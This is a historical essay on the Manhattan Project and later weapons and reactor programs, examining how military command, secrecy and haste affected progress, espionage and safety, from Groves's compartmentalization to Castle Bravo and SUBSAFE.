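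On 1 December Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction. The next day Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. DuPont did the work under contract to the Army, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, with its own engineers in charge. The Chicago scientists were disappointed, since they had hoped to build and operate the production reactors themselves.

### Who led the other bomb programs?

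All the other major powers that attempted a bomb took a different route.

| Country | Who directed the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Army Ordnance from 1939; civilian research bodies from 1942 | Stayed in the laboratory |
| Britain | A civilian science department, under the code name Tube Alloys | Sent its scientists to the American project |
| Soviet Union | Scientists under civilian ministers; security chief Lavrenti Beria by 1945 | First test in 1949 |
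| Japan | Army and Navy, in separate projects | Small research groups, no bomb |

In 1942 the U.S. Army took on the atomic bomb project, while German Army Ordnance, which developed weapons, gave up its uranium project because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Civilian institutes in Germany continued the research on a modest scale. A note in *The Manhattan Project* dates the German program's failure to about the middle of that year. American leaders had the MAUD report's forecast of a bomb within about two years, and they feared that Germany might build one first. The two armies had different estimates of how long it would take to build a bomb from the same physics. German officials had similarly judged Zuse's proposed electronic computer by whether it would be ready in time to affect the war.

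Wallace Akers, who came from the chemical company ICI, led Britain's Tube Alloys project within the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. Britain did not build full-scale plants during the war, so its government never had to decide whether the armed forces should build them. The British case therefore fits the idea that construction brought the Army into the American project, but it is only weak evidence for it.

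The Soviet Union eventually had to build such plants, and it chose an organization that could do so in secret. Igor Kurchatov led the scientific work from 1943 under civilian ministers. By the time of Hiroshima, Beria had taken charge. His security police, which also ran prison camps and major building projects, had guards, spies and a huge supply of forced labor, but they were not the army. The need for secret construction can thus push research toward a powerful state body without putting soldiers in charge.

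The military led Japan's atomic bomb program from early on, but the program achieved little. According to Ord, it grew quickly to about 100 researchers, though the armed forces divided the work between rival projects and shortages kept the bomb from being a high priority. Military leadership therefore did not guarantee large resources.

### Takeover and contract

Radar is the best American comparison, because it was as secret and urgent as the bomb but stayed with the Office of Scientific Research and Development. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, the main center for radar research, worked under a civilian contract throughout the war. By November 1941, the National Defense Research Committee had approved several million dollars for the laboratory but only about $300,000 for uranium research. The armed forces left radar research to MIT even though they knew what they wanted from radar and used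 a great deal of it.

The Army probably took over the bomb project because the bomb required the government to create a new industry. Radar was also secret and in military demand, but physicists could build a working set in a laboratory and pass the design to electronics companies that already had factories. The services then ordered the sets. To finish a bomb, physicists needed several kilograms of material that took tens of thousands of people to produce, in plants that served no other customer.

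Contracts continued after the Army took over. The University of California worked for the Army on terms much like those the OSRD had offered, and DuPont kept its managers. But one customer now controlled every route to the bomb. After the centrifuge was cancelled, Jesse Beams's group at the University of Virginia still had its staff and laboratory, but it could not offer the method to another buyer or publish it. Individual physicists were freer to bargain. Rabi could turn down Los Alamos because the Radiation Laboratory, another war project with a civilian employer, wanted to keep him.

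## What did wartime secrecy achieve, and what did it cost?

After the war, Fermi remarked that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started the secrecy around fission, and that Szilard was mostly responsible. Mark and Scher (2025) quote the remark in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of whether American law would allow the government to classify AI research. The Army later imposed much stricter rules, but the Soviet Union learned far more while those rules were in force than it had from scientific journals.

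### The physicists' own censorship

In March 1939 two experiments at Columbia showed that uranium gave off about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, enough in principle for a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish the results, but Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, wanted to withhold them, and Fermi gave way because he thought the majority should decide. Joliot's refusal to withhold his own results then largely ended the effort to keep such work secret, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Smyth thought Joliot refused because the *Physical Review* had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

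Joliot's team published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April, when it reported how many neutrons fission released. Two days later Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the German war office about nuclear explosives, and Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April. But withholding the team's papers might have gained only a little time. According to Ord, Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction independently, within about a week of one another.

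Szilard had more success in 1940, when he and Pegram persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work as a moderator. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator to slow neutrons so that they split more nuclei. In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite, perhaps with an impure sample, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German program turned instead to heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. A history of classification that Mark and Scher quote suggests that the German effort might have gone quite differently if its scientists had known the American result.

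Germany's mistake about graphite is the best evidence that the physicists' censorship worked, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. British scientists made the same mistake until the Americans corrected them. Soviet physicists got the measurement right and published it in a leading journal, the *Physical Review*, in 1940, but the Germans apparently never noticed. Although a paper by Fermi might have had more effect, Germany did not use the correct result that was already in print.

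Much the same happened with plutonium. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold an article on how uranium might yield a new bomb material. But a group at Berkeley published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other scientists protested. Soviet physicists used that paper only three years later, after spies had alerted them to plutonium. A published result seems to have helped a rival country only if someone there already knew why it mattered.

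### Compartmentalization under Groves

Groves organized the whole project around compartmentalization. Most of the people who ran the separation plants at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making only from the news about Hiroshima. Groves later defended the rule for its efficiency as well as its security, because he thought it kept scientists working on their own problems. But it could also leave workers unaware of the hazards of the material they worked with.

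Many scientists believed that compartmentalization slowed them down. A reactor physicist might know how to solve a problem that was delaying an isotope-separation laboratory, but never hear about it. Szilard complained about this during the war and afterwards blamed compartmentalization for serious delays. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer obtained an exception that let his scientific staff discuss the whole project at a weekly colloquium. In return, they lived behind a fence on a remote site, and censors read their mail.

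Uranium separation shows how security rules could delay progress. According to Ord, the Americans realized only very late in the war that their separation methods worked best at different stages of enrichment, and that running them in series would greatly improve efficiency. The physicist Philip Abelson had developed one of these methods, thermal diffusion, for the Navy, with little contact with the Army's project. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned of Abelson's progress and suggested to Groves that the method could supply slightly enriched uranium to the Army's plants. Groves had a thermal diffusion plant built at Oak Ridge within months. Rivalry between the services probably kept the two projects apart as much as security did, but the security rules made their lack of contact look normal.

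### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project, which it had kept secret for years. Henry Smyth had been writing the history since 1944. Wellerstein's *The Smyth Report* (2017) describes two arguments for publishing it. Bush and Conant thought that citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves worried that the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the project would soon be talking about it.

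Those people could speak freely about anything in the report, but they had to assume that everything else was still secret and covered by the Espionage Act. Groves believed that unclear limits would lead to many small leaks, so he preferred to release some information and protect the rest. The British disliked the idea but gave in under pressure. Truman personally approved the release.

In the spring of 1945 Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman drew up the first declassification rules for the bomb. The rules allowed the release of facts that were already known, fairly obvious, or of no real bearing on the production of bombs. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how this affected one chapter. Smyth sent Oppenheimer a draft in February 1945, and by April Smyth had orders to remove all the work on designing the weapon, the metallurgy of plutonium and much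 of the chemistry, though the nuclear physics could stay. Groves reasoned that an ordinary scientist could not repeat the chemistry and metallurgy without materials that were impossible to get. Groves and Conant also asked Smyth to name more people, because Groves feared that scientists who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit.

As published, the chapter hardly went beyond April 1943 and left out implosion, the method that set off the Nagasaki bomb by squeezing plutonium with explosives. Hanford, which accounted for a fifth of the project's spending, got two paragraphs. For years afterwards, chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters. Later histories repeated the emphasis on physics, so the familiar picture of the bomb as the work of a few physicists comes partly from what the censors let through. Wellerstein adds that Smyth, himself a physicist, naturally found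 physics the most interesting part.

The Army printed only about 1,000 copies of the Smyth Report. Princeton University Press published a trade edition in September, and its 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied to the article that the information in the report was accurate, and that other countries found it useful for teaching but had to work out the details themselves.

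Critics at the time thought Groves had protected the wrong information. Anyone who read the report learned which of the competing methods of making bomb material had worked. For a poorer country, this could be more useful than many of the technical details, because it showed where not to waste money. Groves expected this information to reach the newspapers anyway, and he may have been right, because plants the size of Oak Ridge were hard to conceal after the war.

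### What Germany and the Soviet Union learned

German spies seem to have achieved little against the project, although evidence about their efforts is scarce. The U.S. Army's secrecy rules may explain little of this. German Army Ordnance had given up its own uranium project in 1942, so German intelligence had little reason to search hard for an American one.

Soviet intelligence obtained thousands of pages of documents. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, passed on a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists first heard of its contents. In 1944 Kurchatov noted that the latest batch of documents he had reviewed ran to about 3,000 pages. Another Soviet source later put the total at 10,000 typewritten pages.

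Some of this material corrected basic errors. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator were evenly mixed, and in 1940 they concluded that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they did not have. Early in 1943 they learned from spies that British and American reactors would use natural uranium, and that such reactors would make plutonium. They soon worked out for themselves that natural uranium would work if lumps of it were placed in a lattice within the moderator.

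Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, each described the implosion bomb to the Soviets. Having two separate sources gave them some assurance that the design was not a trick. Von Hippel notes that the Soviet designers feared execution if their first test failed, so they tested the Nagasaki design before any of their own.

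Oppenheimer's colloquium explains at most part of these losses. It let physicists at Los Alamos learn much more than they would have in a strictly divided laboratory, but David Greenglass, a machinist there with a narrow job, still handed over information on the explosive lenses he worked on. Another agent, George Koval, worked at Oak Ridge as a radiation officer. Compartmentalization limited what each spy could take, but Moscow could combine what they sent. Most of the spies acted from political conviction, and some were offended by offers of money, so ordinary checks for debt or greed would not have caught them.

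Ord reports that spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviets one to two years. The higher figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes and rests mainly on the Soviets learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. The Soviet program was tiny in 1943, though, and could not have used all of those 29 months well. If the estimates are right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, instead of in August 1949. American secrecy failed to protect the design, and perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly by perhaps half.

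### Clues from missing names and a missing sentence

Careful readers could notice the censorship. Ord writes that the Soviets realized in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. In the best-known case, in 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on fission and found that the subject had vanished. He wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. The Americans could hardly have avoided this without publishing harmless papers under the missing scientists' names.

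The Smyth Report produced a smaller clue. A sentence in the Army's edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and enough of them can shut a reactor down. Groves considered the point a borderline secret, and the Princeton edition left the sentence out. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation, which claimed to follow the Princeton edition, and found that it included the sentence word for word.

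Ord concludes that the deletion alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. The translation shows that somebody had compared the two editions closely, but not that Soviet engineers would have overlooked the sentence if the Americans had left it in. The censors were also inconsistent, since the 1945 British edition and a 1947 American government reprint both kept the sentence.

Once the United States had bombed Hiroshima, secrecy could no longer hide the most important fact, that an atomic bomb would work. Ord compares a government's decision to build a bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets anything. A country that spends too little loses its money and gets no weapon, and before 1945 nobody knew how much would be enough. The bombing removed most of that risk for other countries, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its program.

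### Who was not told

Secrecy also kept information from American officials who had decisions to make. As a senator, Harry Truman began asking about the project's plants, but the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Nobody briefed him on the project during his nearly three months as vice president, and when he became president on 12 April 1945, the bombing of Hiroshima was less than four months away. In Congress, only a few leaders knew that the money they were approving was for a bomb.

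The scientists knew about the bomb but had little say in how to use it. After Roosevelt restricted policy to a small group in October 1941, Bush told the scientists to leave policy alone and help make the weapon. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from scientists and the politicians spent very little time on it. A panel of four leading physicists did consider policy in June 1945, when the first bomb was almost ready. They looked for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender, and reluctantly reported that they could not find one.

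In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others on the project signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard the full terms of surrender and refused them. The petition spread quickly at Oak Ridge until military authorities halted it. According to the Nuclear Museum, they considered it a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. The rule seemed reasonable, but it made any petition about using the bomb a breach of secrecy. Truman never saw the petition. Ord blames James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, for this. The more usual account is that the petition went up through Army channels and Groves's office held it until the beginning of August.

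Belfield (2022) argues in *Are you really in a race?* that secrecy also helped sustain a false belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb program to deter, and resigned. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

The case is strong for Rotblat but weaker for the project as a whole. One of Belfield's readers pointed out that other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information and stayed. The original mistake came more from German secrecy, and from how little the Allies spied on the German program before 1944, than from anything Groves concealed. Belfield accepts that the scientists were probably right to join, given what they knew. American secrecy mattered mainly later, when better information had arrived but few people were in a position to argue from it.

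After the war, the government kept withholding information from its own officials. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay on the harm such secrecy can do, reports that Truman and other top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, did not know how many bombs the country had. In the 1950s, war planners worked without coordination or stated war aims and ignored many known effects of the weapons. The essay attributes these problems to dividing information by agency and military service. Groves had divided it by task, so that at least a few people at the top could see the whole program.

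### Colossus hidden, ENIAC shown

Britain kept its wartime computers secret after the war, while the United States took the opposite approach. The British government dismantled most of the Colossus machines soon after the war and kept two for its postwar codebreakers, who used them until about 1960. Tommy Flowers, who designed Colossus, burned his drawings on orders. The people who built and ran the machines remained bound by the Official Secrets Act, and officials did not acknowledge Colossus until the mid-1970s. The codebreakers' technical report stayed secret until 2000. The government had a practical motive, because foreign governments would keep trusting similar cipher machines only as long as they did not know anyone could break them.

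In the United States, von Neumann wrote a draft report in June 1945 on EDVAC, the planned successor to ENIAC, drawing on discussions with Eckert, Mauchly and their colleagues. It described a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. To change the task, an operator loads new instructions instead of spending days resetting switches and cables. Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison officer at the Moore School, sent out copies of the report months before the Army showed ENIAC to the press.

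In the summer of 1946 the Army and the Navy funded eight weeks of lectures at the Moore School on how to design electronic computers. The 28 people invited included Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge, who had already borrowed a copy of the EDVAC report for one night, and David Rees, who had worked at Bletchley Park and was now at Manchester.

This openness hurt the inventors. Only von Neumann's name appeared on the report, and in 1947 Army lawyers judged that circulating it counted as publication, which damaged Eckert and Mauchly's hopes of patenting the ideas in the report.

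### Did secrecy cost Britain its lead?

Britain was still among the leaders in computing in early 1951, which weakens the common complaint that it had the first large electronic computing machines and lost the advantage by hiding them. On 21 June 1948, a small experimental machine at Manchester became the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory. Wilkes's EDSAC followed at Cambridge in May 1949. In February 1951, the Manchester firm Ferranti delivered a commercial computer, a few weeks before the US Census Bureau accepted its first UNIVAC from Eckert and Mauchly's company.

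Britain kept its Colossus codebreaking computers secret after the war, but people who knew about them took that knowledge to new projects. Max Newman left Bletchley Park for Manchester in 1945, obtained a grant for a computing laboratory and recruited former colleagues. Alan Turing designed a computer at the National Physical Laboratory and then joined Newman in Manchester. Two engineers who had worked on Colossus under Tommy Flowers built another computer for the defense authorities. They all knew from Colossus that thousands of vacuum tubes could work reliably together, and they could act on that knowledge without describing the machine.

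Bletchley deserves only part of the credit for the Manchester computer, however. Radar engineers Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn built the 1948 machine, having developed a way to store data on a cathode-ray tube. Its stored-program design also owed a good deal to the American EDVAC report. American openness therefore made up for some of what Britain kept secret, so we can't tell from the British case how a country would have fared if everyone had hidden their machines.

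The secrecy did hurt people who needed to convince outsiders. By a much-repeated account, Flowers asked the Bank of England for a loan to build another machine like Colossus, and the bank refused because it doubted the machine would work. He could not reply that he had already built ten. British companies had no wartime success to study or to show to customers. But they still had working computers to sell by 1951, and they fell behind American firms later in the decade, when those firms had a much larger home market and large military orders. Publishing the details of Colossus in 1945 would not have given British companies a market or military orders on that scale.

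## Did military direction make dangerous work safer or riskier?

The Manhattan Project and the weapons programs that followed it exposed workers, hospital patients and islanders to hazards that nobody had handled before. Haste, secrecy and military command were often all present when something went wrong, but military command was not necessarily the cause. Civilian agencies can also hurry and keep secrets, and an officer can order people to slow down, so the cause has to be determined case by case.

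### Could one bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and Teller led a group of physicists studying whether a fission bomb could set off fusion in heavy hydrogen. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, but it needs enormous heat because nuclei repel one another. Teller noticed that a bomb would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on Earth. The heat might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, and if each reaction heated its surroundings enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world.

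Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, his superior. Ord quotes Compton's later recollection that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. The physicists repeated the calculations at once and concluded that the danger appeared only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller also consulted Hans Bethe, a fusion authority who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

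Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the rates at which hot air gains and loses energy, and the 1942 reasoning was probably similar. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy when fast electrons swerve past nuclei and give off X-rays, which mostly escape because air is transparent to them. The safety factor is the ratio of losses to gains, and burning can spread only if this ratio falls below 1.

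The three physicists exaggerated the danger on purpose. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, which gave each a target area of two barns (the unit of area in nuclear physics). Experimenters firing lighter particles at nitrogen had measured target areas of no more than about an eighth of a barn. The physicists also assumed that all the energy of each reaction would stay in the air nearby. Even so, they concluded that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains," according to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

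The margin shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 near a temperature of 10 million electron volts (MeV). That is about 116 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the center of the Sun. But no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. A sphere of air 57 meters in radius, the size the report considered, contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 10 MeV each nucleus carries about 15 MeV on average, so the nuclei alone would need 6 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to fission about 1.2 million kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

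Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory settled the question in 1979, finding that even if the oceans held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

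The physicists got the right answer, but Ord criticizes how they reached it. Nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and the people doing them wanted the bomb to work. He suggests the project could have appointed a "red team" to argue against going ahead and a separate group of physicists to analyze the problem from scratch.

Secrecy partly explains this weakness, but the project could have formed a second team from people who already had clearances. Military command did not cause it, since civilians still directed the research that summer. Haste did not cause it either, because almost three years passed between Teller's question and the first test.

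Outsiders did raise the question once they knew about the bomb. Early in 1946 the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. His letter reached Groves, and Bethe answered the general fear in a public journal that March. Telling a political leader about the risk would have been a poor substitute for this kind of exchange. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, Hitler heard that physicists could not rule out a runaway chain reaction and occasionally joked about it.

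### Castle Bravo

Ord distrusts the wartime calculation mainly because of a mistake Los Alamos made twelve years later, when it had far more experience. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the best estimate and almost twice the upper limit. Ord gives the prediction as 5 megatons, a third of the actual yield.

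The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, another form of hydrogen, which fuses readily. The designers assumed that the heavier isotope, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. They had removed much of it, but Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that only 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7 into tritium and helium, releasing another neutron. Lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6. The exact details of the miscalculation remain classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

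Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation needed to be below 1 percent, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe it was. The comparison is fair in one respect, since experts can overlook a reaction in either kind of calculation. But the Bravo designers were estimating the most likely yield, while the 1946 report made the most dangerous assumption at nearly every step. An error the size of Bravo's, a factor of two and a half, would not have closed a millionfold gap in the amount of bomb material needed.

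Planners misjudged the fallout as well as the yield. Fallout is the radioactive debris that drops from a nuclear cloud. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history published by a US defense agency, traces the contamination of inhabited islands mainly to a wrong model of where that debris would go. After an earlier hydrogen bomb test, code-named Mike, in 1952, monitors could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. Planners inferred that most of it had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would drift for a long time and lose much of its radioactivity.

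For Bravo they therefore assumed that dangerous fallout would come from a column 15 miles wide below the stratosphere. It came instead from the head of the mushroom cloud, which was about 100 miles across and covered more than forty times the area. Large particles fell quickly, and within five hours potentially lethal fallout was reaching the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away.

The planners took several precautions, but these were all based on the same mistaken picture of the cloud. They counted fallout for twelve hours instead of the usual six, included smaller particles, and widened the expected danger zone. They also kept a rule about wind direction that their weather officer wanted to relax. A correct yield figure would not have exposed the mistake, because the planners already expected the cloud to rise well into the stratosphere.

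About 665 islanders received excessive radiation. The authorities evacuated 236 of them and 28 American servicemen, but the islanders had to wait two days, according to the National Security Archive. Fallout also hit 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area. Nobody had warned them of the test, and the danger area was meant to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. One of the crew died that September.

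Percy Clarkson, an Army general, commanded the task force, and Alvin Graves, a civilian physicist, was its scientific director. By then Los Alamos belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so the yield error was a mistake by civilian scientists. Haste probably mattered more for the fallout. After a Soviet test in August 1953, the US government rushed to produce a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, and Bravo became the most important test in that effort. Budgets were also tight. In 1952 the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship before the test, but for Bravo its policy was to avoid evacuations if it could. Secrecy left the fishermen in the path of the fallout.

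### Two deaths with the same plutonium core

Graves had nearly died of radiation himself. On 21 May 1946 he was standing behind Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, who was showing him how to test a plutonium core. A mass of plutonium is critical when each fission causes, on average, one more. Metals such as beryllium reflect escaping neutrons back into the core, so a mass that is safe by itself can become critical when one of these metals surrounds it.

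Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the core and holding it slightly open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and the reaction gave off a burst of radiation. He knocked the shell away, which probably saved the others in the room. He died nine days later, and Graves spent weeks in the hospital.

The same core had already killed Harry Daghlian. On the night of 21 August 1945, he was stacking blocks of tungsten carbide, another reflector, around it when he dropped one onto the assembly. He died 25 days later. He had been working alone except for a guard, which broke the laboratory's rules.

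Secrecy explains little about these accidents, because Daghlian and Slotin both knew exactly what they were handling. Japan had announced its surrender before Daghlian's accident, so neither man was racing to win the war, though the laboratory was preparing bombs for the summer tests at Bikini when Slotin died. No officer told Slotin to use a screwdriver. The scientists had kept considerable freedom from the Army in how they worked, and Slotin was confident enough in his skill to forgo a safer method. Colleagues had warned him, but nobody responsible for safety stopped him. After his death, the laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand and had operators bring the pieces together by remote control.

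### Plutonium injections

Manhattan Project doctors needed to know how much plutonium workers had absorbed. They could measure plutonium in urine, but they did not know what fraction of its plutonium the body excreted each day. If that fraction were 0.01 percent (an illustrative figure), a worker who excreted one unit in a day would be carrying about 10,000 units. To find the fraction, doctors had to start with a known dose.

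Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors injected plutonium into 18 people. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who was in an Army hospital after a car crash. Others were patients at university hospitals in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. A presidential advisory committee on human radiation experiments reported in 1995 that the doctors had not expected the injections to help the patients, and that almost none of the patients had known what they were receiving.

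Worker safety was the motive, and there was some urgency because plutonium production was growing quickly. But the urgency did not require doctors to deceive their patients. The word "plutonium" was secret in 1945, so doctors could not give an honest explanation under the rules and had an excuse not to attempt one.

Military command bears part of the blame, since the project's Army medical staff organized the first injections. But the injections continued under civilian control, and the last took place about six months after the AEC took over. In April 1947 an AEC officer wrote that documents about human experiments should stay secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. By then officials were using secrecy to protect the agency's reputation. The public did not learn most of the patients' names until the 1990s.

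### The uranium store at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge is the clearest case of military secrecy creating a physical danger. Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, described it in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* (1975). His colleague Emilio Segrè visited the separation plant and saw workers moving containers of uranium in solution. Segrè asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

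The Army had considered the danger of an accidental chain reaction. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium-235. A bare metal sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to become critical, but less than one kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water. The radiation from such a reaction could kill anyone nearby, though the solution would not explode like a bomb.

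Compartmentalization had kept this fact from the people who stored the material. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the hazard worked. By Feynman's account, the officer in charge asked for a few minutes to think and then agreed. The engineers redesigned the storage and the process to account for the physics.

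Feynman was a gifted storyteller speaking thirty years later, so he may have embellished the dialogue. If the outline is right, the Army's rule caused the danger, and an Army officer removed the danger almost as soon as someone explained it to him. Military command made the correction quick, but the correction depended on a visitor from another laboratory happening to look at the right container.

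### Rickover's reactors

The strongest evidence that armed forces can handle dangerous technology safely comes from the US Navy. In 1949 Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, took charge of the effort to power submarines with nuclear reactors. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy says its ships have since operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident.

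Rickover worked for both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. If an admiral wanted a ship sooner, Rickover could object as the commission official responsible for its reactor. This gave him independent technical authority, meaning he could settle an engineering question without the consent of the people responsible for cost and schedule. His program, Naval Reactors, also controlled the technology from design through training and operation to disposal, so its engineers could not pass a difficult problem to another office.

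Rickover held the post until 1982. Most American officers change jobs every two or three years, so they can leave before the results of a poor decision appear. Rickover stayed long enough to answer for his designs and to personally interview the officers who would run the reactors. When he left, President Reagan ordered that his successors serve eight-year terms, and Congress later made this law.

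Fault reporting mattered as much as authority. Rickover's representatives at shipyards and laboratories wrote directly to him, so a local commander could not suppress bad news. Ships' captains also reported reactor problems to his office, including small ones. He used these reports to change equipment and training throughout the fleet.

This example may not generalize. The Navy is the main source for its own record, although a serious accident in a foreign harbor would be hard to hide. Rickover was unusually domineering, and critics thought he held back new designs. Conservative engineering was easier for him because he spent decades improving one type of machine, with money from a Congress that admired him.

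Other military reactor programs did worse. In January 1961, three servicemen died at SL-1, a small Idaho reactor in the US Army's power program, after one of them raised the central control rod much too far by hand. The design allowed that single rod to start a runaway reaction, and operators had reported sticking rods for months. That July, a cooling system failed on the Soviet submarine *K-19*, which the navy had rushed into service. Crew members entered the reactor compartment to improvise a repair, and eight of them died within weeks. All three programs were under military command and Cold War pressure, so military command alone cannot explain their different safety records.

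### After the *Thresher*

Rickover's methods applied to only part of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst and let in seawater. The reactor shut down, and the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks failed to bring the boat up, probably because ice blocked its air lines.

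The shipyard had already found substandard pipe joints on the *Thresher*. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that workers had tested 145 of the boat's roughly 3,000 brazed joints with a new ultrasonic method and found 14 percent substandard. If the sample was typical, the boat went to sea with about 420 bad joints. The shipyard tested only as many joints as it could without delaying the boat.

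The Navy responded within months by creating SUBSAFE, a program deliberately limited to keeping water out of submarines and bringing them back to the surface if it gets in. A submarine may not dive without certification. Builders must produce written proof that each critical part is made of the right material and has been tested. Auditors from outside the shipyard check the records and the work. A project manager who wants to accept a substandard part needs the agreement of a separate technical authority.

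According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not fully SUBSAFE certified. Better steel, electronics and training must account for part of the improvement. But SUBSAFE corrected the specific failure at the shipyard, where the people who found the bad joints had no power to delay the schedule.

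### Can an organization prevent accidents?

Social scientists have argued over whether records like the Navy's result from good organization or good luck. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow held that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Backups may make matters worse because each one adds complexity. Perrow's leading example was a nuclear power station.

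Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that rarely had serious accidents. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. They found that leaders put safety first, several people checked the same task and staff trained constantly. Junior staff also had the authority to stop an operation, and even a low-ranking sailor can halt a landing on a carrier.

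The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the American military's control of nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in the records, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the optimists. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

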